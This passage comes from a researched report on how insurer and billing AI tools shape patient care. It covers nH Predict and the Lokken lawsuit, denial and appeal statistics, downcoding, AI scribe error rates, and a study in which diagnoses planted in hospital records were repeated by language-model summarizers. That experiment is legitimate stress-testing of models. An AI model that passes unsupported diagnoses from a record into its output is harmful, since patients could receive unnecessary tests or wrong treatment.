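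Plans could support their case with data they should already have. For each new diagnosis from a home visit or an AI prompt, a plan could report whether a physician confirmed it and whether treatment began within, say, 90 days. The plan could also compare diagnoses that raise its payment with equally serious ones that don't. If the visits and prompts exist to find untreated illness, the plan should look for both kinds and follow up on both equally often.

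## How do insurers' claims tools change the care patients get?

An insurer's claims tool can determine whether a patient gets care, because few patients can afford weeks in a nursing home while they dispute a refusal. Medicare Advantage plans receive a fixed amount per member, so they generally make more money when they pay for less care. The best-known claims tool, nH Predict, resembles the predictions of care use from claims data that American medical device law exempts as administrative.

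### What nH Predict estimates

naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. Much of that care takes place in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. nH Predict compares each new patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

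UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a program that estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function she will regain, how much therapy she will get, what help she will need at discharge, and her risk of returning to the hospital. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, can use these estimates to arrange home care or safety equipment in time.

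The coordinator also uses the estimate to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs the facility. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. UnitedHealth says that only medical directors can deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

Even if this account is right, the estimate influences when someone considers ending a patient's coverage. Under Medicare's criteria, coverage depends on whether the patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, she can get only in a facility, not on how long similar patients stayed.

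### The prediction and the staff target

A length-of-stay estimate can be accurate on average and still be wrong for most patients. Suppose ten similar patients need 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 17, 18, 20, 22 and 23 days. Their average is 16.6 days, so a model that predicts 16.6 days for each has an average error of zero. If the plan stops paying after day 17, four of the patients lose a total of 15 days of needed care.

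Pressure to end coverage on day 17 allegedly came from a separate target; the prediction itself does not require it. Potter, citing reporting by the news site STAT, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of 16.6 days is about four hours. A coordinator would have had almost no room for differences between patients if naviHealth applied the goal to each one, though she could have offset a long stay with a short one if it applied the goal to her average.

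The target could affect care even if no medical director saw an estimate, because coordinators choose which cases to refer. It could also make the model look more accurate than it is, because the predictions come true once staff end stays near the predicted day. In the example, the average stay would fall to 15.1 days, and a model retrained on those stays would predict less care for the next patient.

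### What the Senate found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It is mostly about prior authorization for admission to a facility, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about when a stay ends.

| UnitedHealthcare's denials of prior authorization requests | 2019 | 2022 |
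|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

A regulator who saw only the first row, which was the only one that plans had to disclose, would have noticed almost nothing.

Nursing-facility denials rose when naviHealth took over reviewing these requests, a change that UnitedHealthcare announced in 2021 and that had its first full year in 2022. But the timing doesn't show that nH Predict caused the denials. A January 2022 presentation described coordinators using the program to determine the "optimal" placement for a patient still in the hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions, and that the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise. UnitedHealth said in a 2026 court filing that coordinators have not used the program in any part of these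 reviews since May 2023, which implies that they used it in some way before then.

Some patients UnitedHealthcare refused may have done well at home. Its denial rate for home health services fell over the same period, and many more members used them. Whether home care was an adequate substitute depends on the patient and can't be determined from denial rates.

The CVS documents are better evidence about objectives. CVS built a model to "Maximize Approvals" for hospital and other inpatient admissions. When it tested the model, CVS found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought should be denied. These "mistake" approvals were ten times as common for post-acute care as for ordinary hospital admissions. A model built for another objective would have produced different results for some of the same patients' requests. This is an example of objective propagation,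 except that the company could see the effect in its own tests.

CVS calculated that denying inpatient requests saved it more than $660 million in 2018. By 2022 it had put aside a plan to require fewer authorizations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Its denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable, but the number of requests it reviewed grew by 57.5% while enrollment grew by about 40%. An insurer can therefore restrict more care without raising its denial rate.

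### Where the lawsuit stands

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in November 2023. The suit alleges that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of physicians to end coverage.

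In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the question is whether the company kept that promise. The court may therefore never decide whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation.

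The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gives the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence about nH Predict's objective. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on what the developers wanted the tool to achieve, whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. It must also produce records on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. The court did not require the source code, data or rules, but the goals and bonuses may be better evidence of the tool's purpose than the code.

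The order does not settle whether nH Predict decides coverage. In August 2026 the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defense based on the government's approval of its premiums, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). The plaintiffs say members overpaid for a physician's review they did not get. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) set December 31, 2026, as the deadline for asking the court to certify the class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

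Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) reviews 12 entries from litigation databases and 19 reported harms. Eleven of the 12 legal entries involve tools that insurers or state agencies, rather than physicians, used to make decisions about care. Two suits appear twice, so such tools account for nine of the ten separate suits. Because the databases collect controversies, the review can't show how often these tools cause harm.

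Mansi and Riedl found that when tools for physicians worked badly, the physicians complained and the makers usually withdrew the tools, whereas patients harmed by an insurer's tool had to sue. The insurer's staff used the tool, and they had less reason to complain if it saved money.

### What appeals can and can't show

PHTI reports that patients and providers appeal 12% of Medicare Advantage denials and that plans overturn 82% of the appealed denials, or about 10% of all denials. The 82% rate doesn't measure how often denials are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed because the provider adds a missing document. Nobody appeals the other 88% of denials, and these figures don't show how many of them were mistaken.

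A random sample of denials avoids this problem. In a 2022 study, the federal Inspector General's reviewers checked a sample of denials that 15 large plans issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 82%, but with millions of denials a year, it still amounts to many patients.

The problem may be worse for nursing facility admissions. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) covers requests from June 2024, and PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) gives the main figures. Plans denied 12% of admission requests, patients or providers appealed 18% of the denials, and plans overturned 95% of those they appealed. For every 1,000 requests, that means 120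 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals, with about 98 denials never appealed.

Plans overturned a much smaller share of appealed denials for two more intensive kinds of care: 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Plans therefore don't give in to everyone who appeals, and the 95% figure suggests a problem particular to nursing-facility requests, though it could lie partly in the paperwork. For naviHealth's denials, the figure was 97%, according to the news site Puresource News.

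The Lokken complaint alleges that only 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that those who did won about 90% of the time. This is the source of the "90% error rate" that people often attribute to nH Predict. If the complaint is right, that figure is based only on the denials that patients appealed, about two in every thousand.

Appeals this rare also do little to discourage denials. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. If a plan would pay the same for a stay, and patients appealed and won at the June 2024 rates, each denial would save the plan about $13,300 on average, or $13,120 if it lost every appeal, before the cost of any home care.

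In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to predict which patients would appeal denials of post-acute care and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to find its mistakes and approve those requests at once. It could also approve only the requests of patients likely to appeal. Its overturn rate would then fall, but patients who never appeal would be no better off.

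### Savings from prior authorization

Less care is not always worse care. The best evidence comes from *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, a 2023 working paper by the economists Zarek Brot-Goldberg, Samantha Burn, Timothy Layton and Boris Vabson. They studied Medicare drug plans, to which the government randomly assigns many low-income members. Because some plans required authorization for a given drug and others did not, they could compare similar people under different rules.

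When a plan required authorization for a drug, use of that drug fell by 26.8%. About half of the patients who stopped getting it took a related drug instead, and the rest took nothing. The restrictions saved $96 per member per year, or 3.6% of drug spending, and cost about $10 in paperwork. Economists estimated that the savings probably exceeded what patients would have paid for the drugs they gave up.

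These are large savings for little paperwork, and some of the patients who switched probably lost nothing. The effect on the half who took no drug is harder to judge, because the amount low-income people would pay for a medicine is a poor guide to how much it helps them. The results for drugs also may not apply to an elderly person who can't yet walk to the bathroom. Physicians view prior authorization much more negatively. In a 2023 American Medical Association survey, 94% reported that it delayed care, and 80% said it led patients to abandon treatment. But physicians do the paperwork and don't see the savings, and a survey can't show what would have happened without prior authorization.

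A claims tool that reduces care might be removing waste, harming patients, or both. An insurer that measured only the savings could not tell which.

### When both sides automate

Prior authorization affects care partly because physicians may choose another drug to avoid the paperwork. AI could remove much of that burden. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three commercial models write letters for 45 fictional patients with conditions ranging from arthritis to cancer. Each model's letters averaged between 11.69 and 11.98 on a 12-point scale, and a check of all 135 letters found no invented clinical facts.

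The letters were weaker on administrative details, and often left out billing codes or failed to say how long the authorization should last. These omissions could lead an insurer to refuse a sound request, but a hospital's software could easily add the missing items. Awan and Raza did not send the letters to insurers, so their study doesn't show whether the letters would win more approvals.

Insurers' tools save time too. In UnitedHealthcare's 2021 tests, software that pointed reviewers to evidence in the records cut review time by six to ten minutes per request. If providers can send requests faster and insurers can refuse them faster, both have time for more rounds. Participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiplied the messages about a single request.

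Michelle Mello and colleagues examine this contest in *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. They see real potential for AI to make the process more efficient but warn that it could amplify existing flaws, partly because people may defer to the software's recommendations. Citing the article, PHTI says that faster steps have not yet been shown to lower the average cost per claim once the price of the AI is included.

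Some newer products are designed to settle coverage requests during the visit. In an example from PHTI, a physician requests 18 physical therapy sessions. The software replies that the guideline supports 12, which the plan could approve immediately, and lists the information needed to consider more. Optum, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, reports that a pilot of its drug authorization tool with Cleveland Clinic cut appeals by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%.

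Using the insurer's tool during an appointment could spare patients a long wait, but it could also influence what the physician orders. A busy physician may order 12 sessions because that number requires no further work, and the insurer's records will then contain no denial or appeal. If the patient needed 18, the harm would not appear in any of the figures that regulators now collect.

### Downcoding and practices without AI

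Insurers are also using software to cut payments after the visit, partly in response to a rise in coding that they attribute to AI. On October 1, 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for higher-level office visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the original code, according to DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026). Other insurers compare a physician's visit levels with those of peers who treat similar patients.

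A rule like Cigna's can penalize the wrong practice. Suppose two physicians each manage a patient's diabetes and high blood pressure, which justifies billing at level 4. One uses a scribe that documents every decision, while the other writes three short lines. The insurer's software is more likely to cut the second physician's claim, even though she did the same work and may not be billing high-level codes more often than before.

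She can dispute the cut, but it may not be worth her time. At Medicare's prices, winning would recover $40.42. If a dispute costs her practice $25 in staff time, about what a round of prior authorization costs a provider, she needs more than a 62% chance of winning to come out ahead. A practice whose software can write the dispute for $2 needs only about a 5% chance.

| 200 claims cut from level 4 to level 3 | Staff write the disputes | Software writes the disputes |
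|---|---|---|
| Cost of disputing all of them | $5,000 | $400 |
| Money recovered if half succeed | $4,042 | $4,042 |
| Net result | –$958 | $3,642 |

The number of claims, success rate and cost per dispute are invented. PHTI says that practices without AI, many of them small or rural, may lose revenue in this way, but nobody seems to have measured the loss. Some insurers have paused or withdrawn their policies after physicians and state regulators objected. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

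A lower visit level can mean a smaller bill for the patient, but lower pay for physicians may eventually reduce the care available. Clemens and Gottlieb found that physicians supply more care when Medicare pays more, so they could also supply less when they are paid less. If a rural practice cuts back, its patients may have no other practice nearby.

### Medicare's own test

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, but it is now testing AI-assisted review through a program called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Medicare announced in 2025 that the test would run in six states from 2026 to 2031 and cover selected services with a history of overuse, such as skin substitutes and some knee procedures. It excludes emergency care. Licensed clinicians, not software, must make the final decision to refuse a request.

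The technology companies that run the reviews receive a share of the money saved by preventing care that Medicare considers wasteful. This payment gives a WISeR contractor a reason to refuse doubtful requests, just as DxID's fee gave that company a reason to suggest doubtful diagnoses. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, including the experience of patients and providers, which should weaken the incentive. How much it weakens will depend on whether anyone rechecks the refusals that nobody appeals.

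WISeR could produce unusually good evidence, since Medicare can compare similar patients in states with and without the program. Besides spending, Medicare would need to track what happened to patients after a refusal, including whether they got another treatment or were hospitalized.

### Does human review protect patients?

Several laws now require a person to make or review a denial. Federal rules require an appropriate health professional to review a Medicare Advantage plan's medical denials. A February 2024 memo to the plans says software may help predict a length of stay, but a plan can't end a patient's care on the prediction alone. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only qualified professionals to make medical denials and requires AI tools to consider the patient's own history, not just group data. Texas bars reviewers from using an automated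 system, even in part, to make a denial. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually.

The state laws offer little protection to the patients most affected by nH Predict, because federal law generally overrides those laws for Medicare Advantage, as it did most of the claims in the Lokken case.

Human review may also achieve little. UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS told the Senate that people made their final denials, but the high overturn rates for nursing facilities occurred under that system. In a separate case, plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used a program called PxDx to sign batches of denials at about one per second, which would have left them no time to read patients' records.

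Software can influence even a careful reviewer. When UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those needing human review, reviews became faster and the denial rate rose. The company said the process had found evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, but people were still making the denials, and their decisions changed when they used the tool. The Senate subcommittee recommended stronger rules to keep predictive software from unduly influencing reviewers, because staff may feel pressure to accept the software's recommendations.

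An insurer could test whether its software influences physicians' decisions by giving the same records to two groups of physicians and showing only one group the software's recommendations. Independent specialists would then judge the cases on which the groups disagreed. If the group with the software denied more claims and the specialists agreed with those denials, the software would be finding real waste. If the specialists mostly sided with the other group, the physicians using the software would be approving its mistakes. Both groups should work under their usual targets and time limits, because physicians may be much harder to sway without those pressures.

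## What happens when codes written for payment are reused as medical facts?

The best evidence that reusing payment data can harm patients comes from a widely used algorithm that treated the cost of care as a measure of illness. There is also evidence that billing codes end up in patients' records as diagnoses, and that AI models repeat doubtful diagnoses from those records. Nobody seems to know how often this changes a patient's treatment.

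### A patient who saw his billing codes

In 2009 Dave deBronkart, a kidney cancer survivor, moved his records from Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, to Google Health, a service where patients could keep their medical data. His list of conditions there wrongly included chronic lung disease, according to eWeek's *Google Health Responds to Inaccuracy Claims* (2009).

A hospital had sent Google the diagnosis codes from a patient's insurance claims. Google (2009) explained how such codes can be wrong even when no one is dishonest. If no code fits the patient exactly, someone picks one that is close enough for billing. In other cases, the code names a disease the physician is trying to rule out, and the code stays on the record even if the patient turns out not to have that disease.

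The hospital's chief information officer, John Halamka, conceded in GeekDoctor's *Lessons Learned from e-Patient Dave* (2009) that sharing billing data as clinical history had been a mistake. He added that a diagnosis of low potassium five years ago doesn't mean the patient has a problem today. The hospital stopped sending claims codes and sent only the problem list, a list of conditions that clinicians keep for their own use.

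That solution worked because the hospital had two separate lists. If a billing prompt leads a physician to add a diagnosis to the clinical problem list, that list is no more reliable than the billing list.

### Following one false diagnosis

Suppose a health plan's software suggests chronic kidney disease for a 72-year-old woman with healthy kidneys, and her physician accepts the suggestion without checking. The diagnosis goes into her medical note and onto a claim, and the plan's payment rises. The government alleged that DxID got diagnoses into records in a similar way.

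The diagnosis may then reach her problem list. Something similar happened in deBronkart's case, where claims were turned into a list of conditions, although that list was in the patient's own account. Her next clinician might see the entry and lower the dose of a drug or order extra blood tests. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how often clinicians act on diagnoses added for payment.

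In a comment under Halamka's post, deBronkart wrote that American insurers feed billing data into a shared databank called the MIB, which they use to catch applicants who hide an illness. If he is right, the woman might have to explain a disease she never had when she applies for life insurance. Most American health insurers can no longer turn people down for existing illnesses. His comment is the only evidence for this, and it gives no example of a refusal.

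If she is later hospitalized, the diagnosis could also affect the hospital's quality score. Some scores compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected from its patients' recorded diagnoses. Suppose 50 patients die and 50 deaths were expected. If added diagnoses raise the expected number to 55, the hospital appears to have 9% fewer deaths than expected, though nobody's care has improved. This hypothetical example doesn't show that false codes have changed any real hospital's score.

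Finally, a developer might train a model on her record. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) warns that a recorded diagnosis is only a proxy for disease, and that the meaning of a code can shift between hospitals or coding rules. A model trained to detect kidney disease from such codes will learn that this woman has it. Testing the model against the same codes won't reveal the mistake, because the wrong answer will be marked correct. The paper argues that this risk exists but doesn't measure the harm, though developers do train models on claims data.

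### What AI readers do with a doubtful diagnosis

AI tools now read charts as well as write them, so one tool's mistake can end up in another tool's summary. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this with the records of 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a critical care database that predates AI scribes.

Seven open-weight language models were given the notes from each stay and asked to write the hospital-course section of the discharge summary, which describes what happened during the stay. The results were compared with the section a clinician had written. The models were three versions of Gemma 4, two Llama models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B.

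The first experiment was about note bloat, the build-up of repetitive text in a record. The researchers had Qwen summarize the earlier notes, then inserted the summaries until they made up 5% to 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of text in the same places, but either copied it from earlier human notes or took it from generic templates.

When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, all seven models wrote sections that overlapped less with the clinician's wording, by 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points, than when the added text was copied from human notes. When AI summaries made up half the record, an AI judge rated the main model's accuracy 0.43 to 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with template text or copied snippets. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest, at about half the variation between runs.

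When Qwen reworded the copied notes but kept their content, the scores barely changed, so AI wording alone did not cause the drop. The AI summaries seem to have led the main model to include more detail. At the one-quarter level, it made about four more statements per section, and the share of statements that the clinician's version supported fell by 3.7 points. The share that contradicted the clinician's version hardly changed, so many of the extra statements may have been true details that the clinician chose to leave out.

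The second experiment is closer to the case of the woman with healthy kidneys. It tested diagnostic overcall, the recording of a possible diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support. For each record, the researchers chose a diagnosis absent from it. Qwen reworded one passage without changing its meaning, then made a second version that mentioned the new diagnosis as possible or suspected. The two records were otherwise identical.

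The table shows how often a model mentioned the planted diagnosis after reading the second version but not after reading the first. Related diagnoses are ones that often occur with the patient's main illness. Qwen is missing because it also scored the answers.

| Model that read the record | Related diagnosis | Unrelated diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B (main model) | 24.6% | 16.1% |
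| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% |

The models almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. Their instructions told them to add no diagnoses of their own and to preserve any doubt in the notes, so a model that repeated the planted diagnosis was arguably following them. The two models that summarized the original records most accurately also repeated the planted diagnosis most often, so more accurate models may offer less protection against a bad record.

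The length of the planted text also mattered. When Nemotron wrote it, typically adding five or six words where Qwen had added 16, the main model repeated only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones.

Standard quality scores missed the problem almost completely. Only two of 70 comparisons showed a detectable change, and both changes were tiny.

One of the researchers, a clinician, checked 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered record, and agreed with the AI scorer on 22. The clinician judged that only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses were truly unsupported. The main model had repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. (Seven out of 14 isn't a natural rate, because the sample deliberately included equal numbers of repeated and unrepeated diagnoses.)

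The study doesn't show what happens with the strongest current models, or after several rounds of AI notes. The planted diagnoses were also chosen by how often they occur together, without regard to payment. But American coding rules let a hospital bill for a diagnosis that is still "possible" at discharge as if it were confirmed. A doubtful diagnosis that an AI copies into a discharge summary could therefore become a definite one on the claim.

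### When cost stands in for need

The clearest case of a financial measure being used as a medical one involves no false codes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

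The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnosis codes, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients in the top 3% of predicted costs for the program and asked physicians to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

The algorithm predicted costs accurately. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year than those of White patients with the same number of conditions, because Black patients received less care. The algorithm therefore understated Black patients' needs even though it met its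 objective.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
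| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The better-known figures, 17.7% and 46.5%, come from a separate simulation. It replaced healthier White patients above the original algorithm's cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff.

Predicting cost made some sense, because the program was partly meant to save money and the sickest patients usually cost more. Optum, which made the algorithm, repeated the analysis and got the same results, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. But the company called the conclusion "misleading", saying that cost was only one of the things health systems should consider, along with the physician's expertise.

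The hospital's data give little reason for confidence in that safeguard, because physicians corrected only a little of the algorithm's error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9%.

### What has happened since 2019

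The researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined cost with health. In the manufacturer's national data, the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 extra chronic conditions to 7,758. In a letter, New York regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to prove the algorithm wasn't biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. It isn't clear how that investigation ended.

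Later research has mostly produced ways to find or reduce the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method that could pick out the least biased label using only 1,024 patients. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) proposes that developers check what a label measures, and for whom, before anyone uses the model. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) applied a similar idea to Medicare's payments to health plans. Using data on 4.4 million people, they directed more money to plans for members of minority groups without making the payment formula less accurate overall. These studies do not show how many health systems have stopped using cost to decide who needs care.

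A count of illnesses can also be distorted, because it depends partly on diagnosis codes. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions, and a program assigns a nurse to anyone with five. If a billing tool adds a fifth to one patient's record, only that patient gets a nurse. A hospital could therefore replace a label distorted by unequal access to care with one distorted by coding software. Laboratory results, which Obermeyer and colleagues used to check their findings, are harder for a billing tool to change.

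### How often are scribes wrong, and who notices?

Not every false entry comes from a billing objective. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in 2024, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts.

They found omissions in 18% of those drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real but misplaced information in 9.3%. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another recorded a history of osteoporosis without evidence, and a third wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Most errors were minor, but 5.3% of the drafts had at least one that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. If the rated drafts were typical, the pilot produced about 400 drafts with such an error.

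Other studies give much lower figures, partly because they count errors per sentence. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026) cites rates of about 1.5% for invented content and 3.5% for omissions across nearly 13,000 sentences. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note with a 1.5% rate of invention per sentence would have a 26% chance of containing invented content.

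Physicians at UC Davis changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of the drafts untouched. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Editing figures can't show whether a physician read an untouched draft carefully or clicked "approve" without checking it. Physicians may have read the untouched drafts carefully and found them correct, since two-thirds of the rated drafts had no problems.

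Having people check notes can help a great deal. *For the record* (2026), a research review, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made with speech recognition. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

Physicians may read AI-written notes less carefully as the tools improve. Robert Wachter, who chairs UCSF's department of medicine, doubts that a physician who has just seen 49 perfect notes will read the fiftieth closely. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) reports that UCSF has no technical check that physicians read a note before signing it.

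### Who is liable for the note?

Shryock reports that the physician who signs a note is liable for its errors in nearly every scenario, and that vendors' contracts usually limit the vendors' liability. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that no public malpractice cases were tied to AI scribes as of September. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer whom Brady interviewed, cautioned that "that doesn't mean there are zero". Patients have sued three California health systems, but over recording visits without consent.

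The vendor chooses how readily the software suggests a code, but the physician who accepts the suggestion carries most of the legal risk. Vendors therefore have little reason to worry about what a false diagnosis does to a patient later.

### A mistaken note and a tilted one

An AI scribe would still make mistakes if it weren't designed to increase revenue. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), two scribes recorded simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12, though no one stood to gain from the errors.

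By contrast, a note biased toward payment favors whatever raises the bill. The UC Davis survey can't show whether its scribe's notes were biased this way, because it had no question about whether each error would have raised or lowered the bill. Another hospital could easily add that question, since physicians needed a median of only 38 seconds to fill in the form.

Payment may also keep a false diagnosis in the record longer. A Medicare plan needs a supporting visit each year to be paid for a diagnosis, so it has a reason to prompt for kidney disease every year. The same incentive applies to diagnoses from home assessments and to anemia codes after childbirth, though the anemia codes affect payment for only one hospital stay. By contrast, a physician can delete a spouse's medication entered in the wrong chart without reducing anyone's revenue.

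A false entry that leads a patient to take the wrong drug does the same harm whatever caused it. The cause matters for preventing more false entries, because better accuracy and closer review won't change which diagnoses the software prompts for.

### When a fuller record helps

Fuller notes can also protect patients. If the 72-year-old woman really had kidney disease and her physician had never written it down, a billing prompt could lead the physician to record it, which would help the next clinician choose a safer drug. Some of the most serious errors at UC Davis were omissions, including a CT scan that the clinician had discussed but was missing from the scribe's note.

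In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (2026), a small study, clinicians generally found AI notes clear, well organized and useful, but rated their thoroughness and accuracy somewhat lower. Participants in the psychiatric study thought a scribe's prompts could catch missed steps, such as a risk assessment, but worried that its summaries might influence their judgment too much.

Patients can also help correct the record if they can see what it contains. Gunther Eysenbach, a physician who commented on Halamka's post in 2009, argued that the hospital should have left the billing codes visible, with a warning, and let patients correct them. He pointed out that researchers used the same codes, so hiding them from deBronkart did not fix the data.

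## How could risk tiers take account of a tool's objective?

To account for a tool's objective in its risk tiers, a hospital or regulator could check who gains from the tool's output and whether that output can change someone's care or bill. Tools that raise concerns on both points would get extra scrutiny, such as audits against visit recordings. There is some evidence that audits and price changes work, but most other safeguards are untested.

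The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) told the Department of Health and Human Services that oversight of a health AI tool already varies with how and where people use it, not necessarily with its technical design. But two tools with the same use can have different objectives. For example, two AI scribes may draft notes for the same clinic, while only one vendor measures success by revenue per visit.

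### Five tests

The five tests below are an original proposal, and no regulator appears to use them as a set. A hospital could apply most of them with documents it already has or could demand before signing a contract.

The first test is which metric the vendor uses to tune and sell the tool. A hospital could ask for the vendor's sales material, the default settings, and the scores the vendor uses to judge whether a new version is better. HLTH (2026), a health-industry events company, reports that one scribe vendor advertises roughly $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician. An analyst interviewed in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* says of such tools' effect on billing, "It all just depends on how they're tuned."

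The second is whether anyone's income depends on the output. A vendor that charges a flat subscription earns the same whether a visit is coded level 3 or level 4, whereas DxID kept up to 20% of the revenue from the diagnoses it found. The user's income matters too, as do staff bonuses and targets. The developers of nH Predict may have aimed only for accuracy, but naviHealth allegedly expected its staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. A regulator that checked only the vendor's metric would have missed that target.

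The third question is who acts on the output next. An insurer's claims department that reads a diagnosis code can change a payment, while a physician who reads a message about low sodium can order a blood test. The hospital would have to reassess the tool whenever someone found a new use for its output. Beth Israel Deaconess found such a use for billing codes when it sent them to Google as a medical history.

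The fourth is whether the affected person can see the output and contest it. A patient can often read the visit note and dispute the bill, but she can't see that a prompt led to one of her diagnoses. A right to appeal may also offer little protection in practice, since few nursing-facility denials are appealed.

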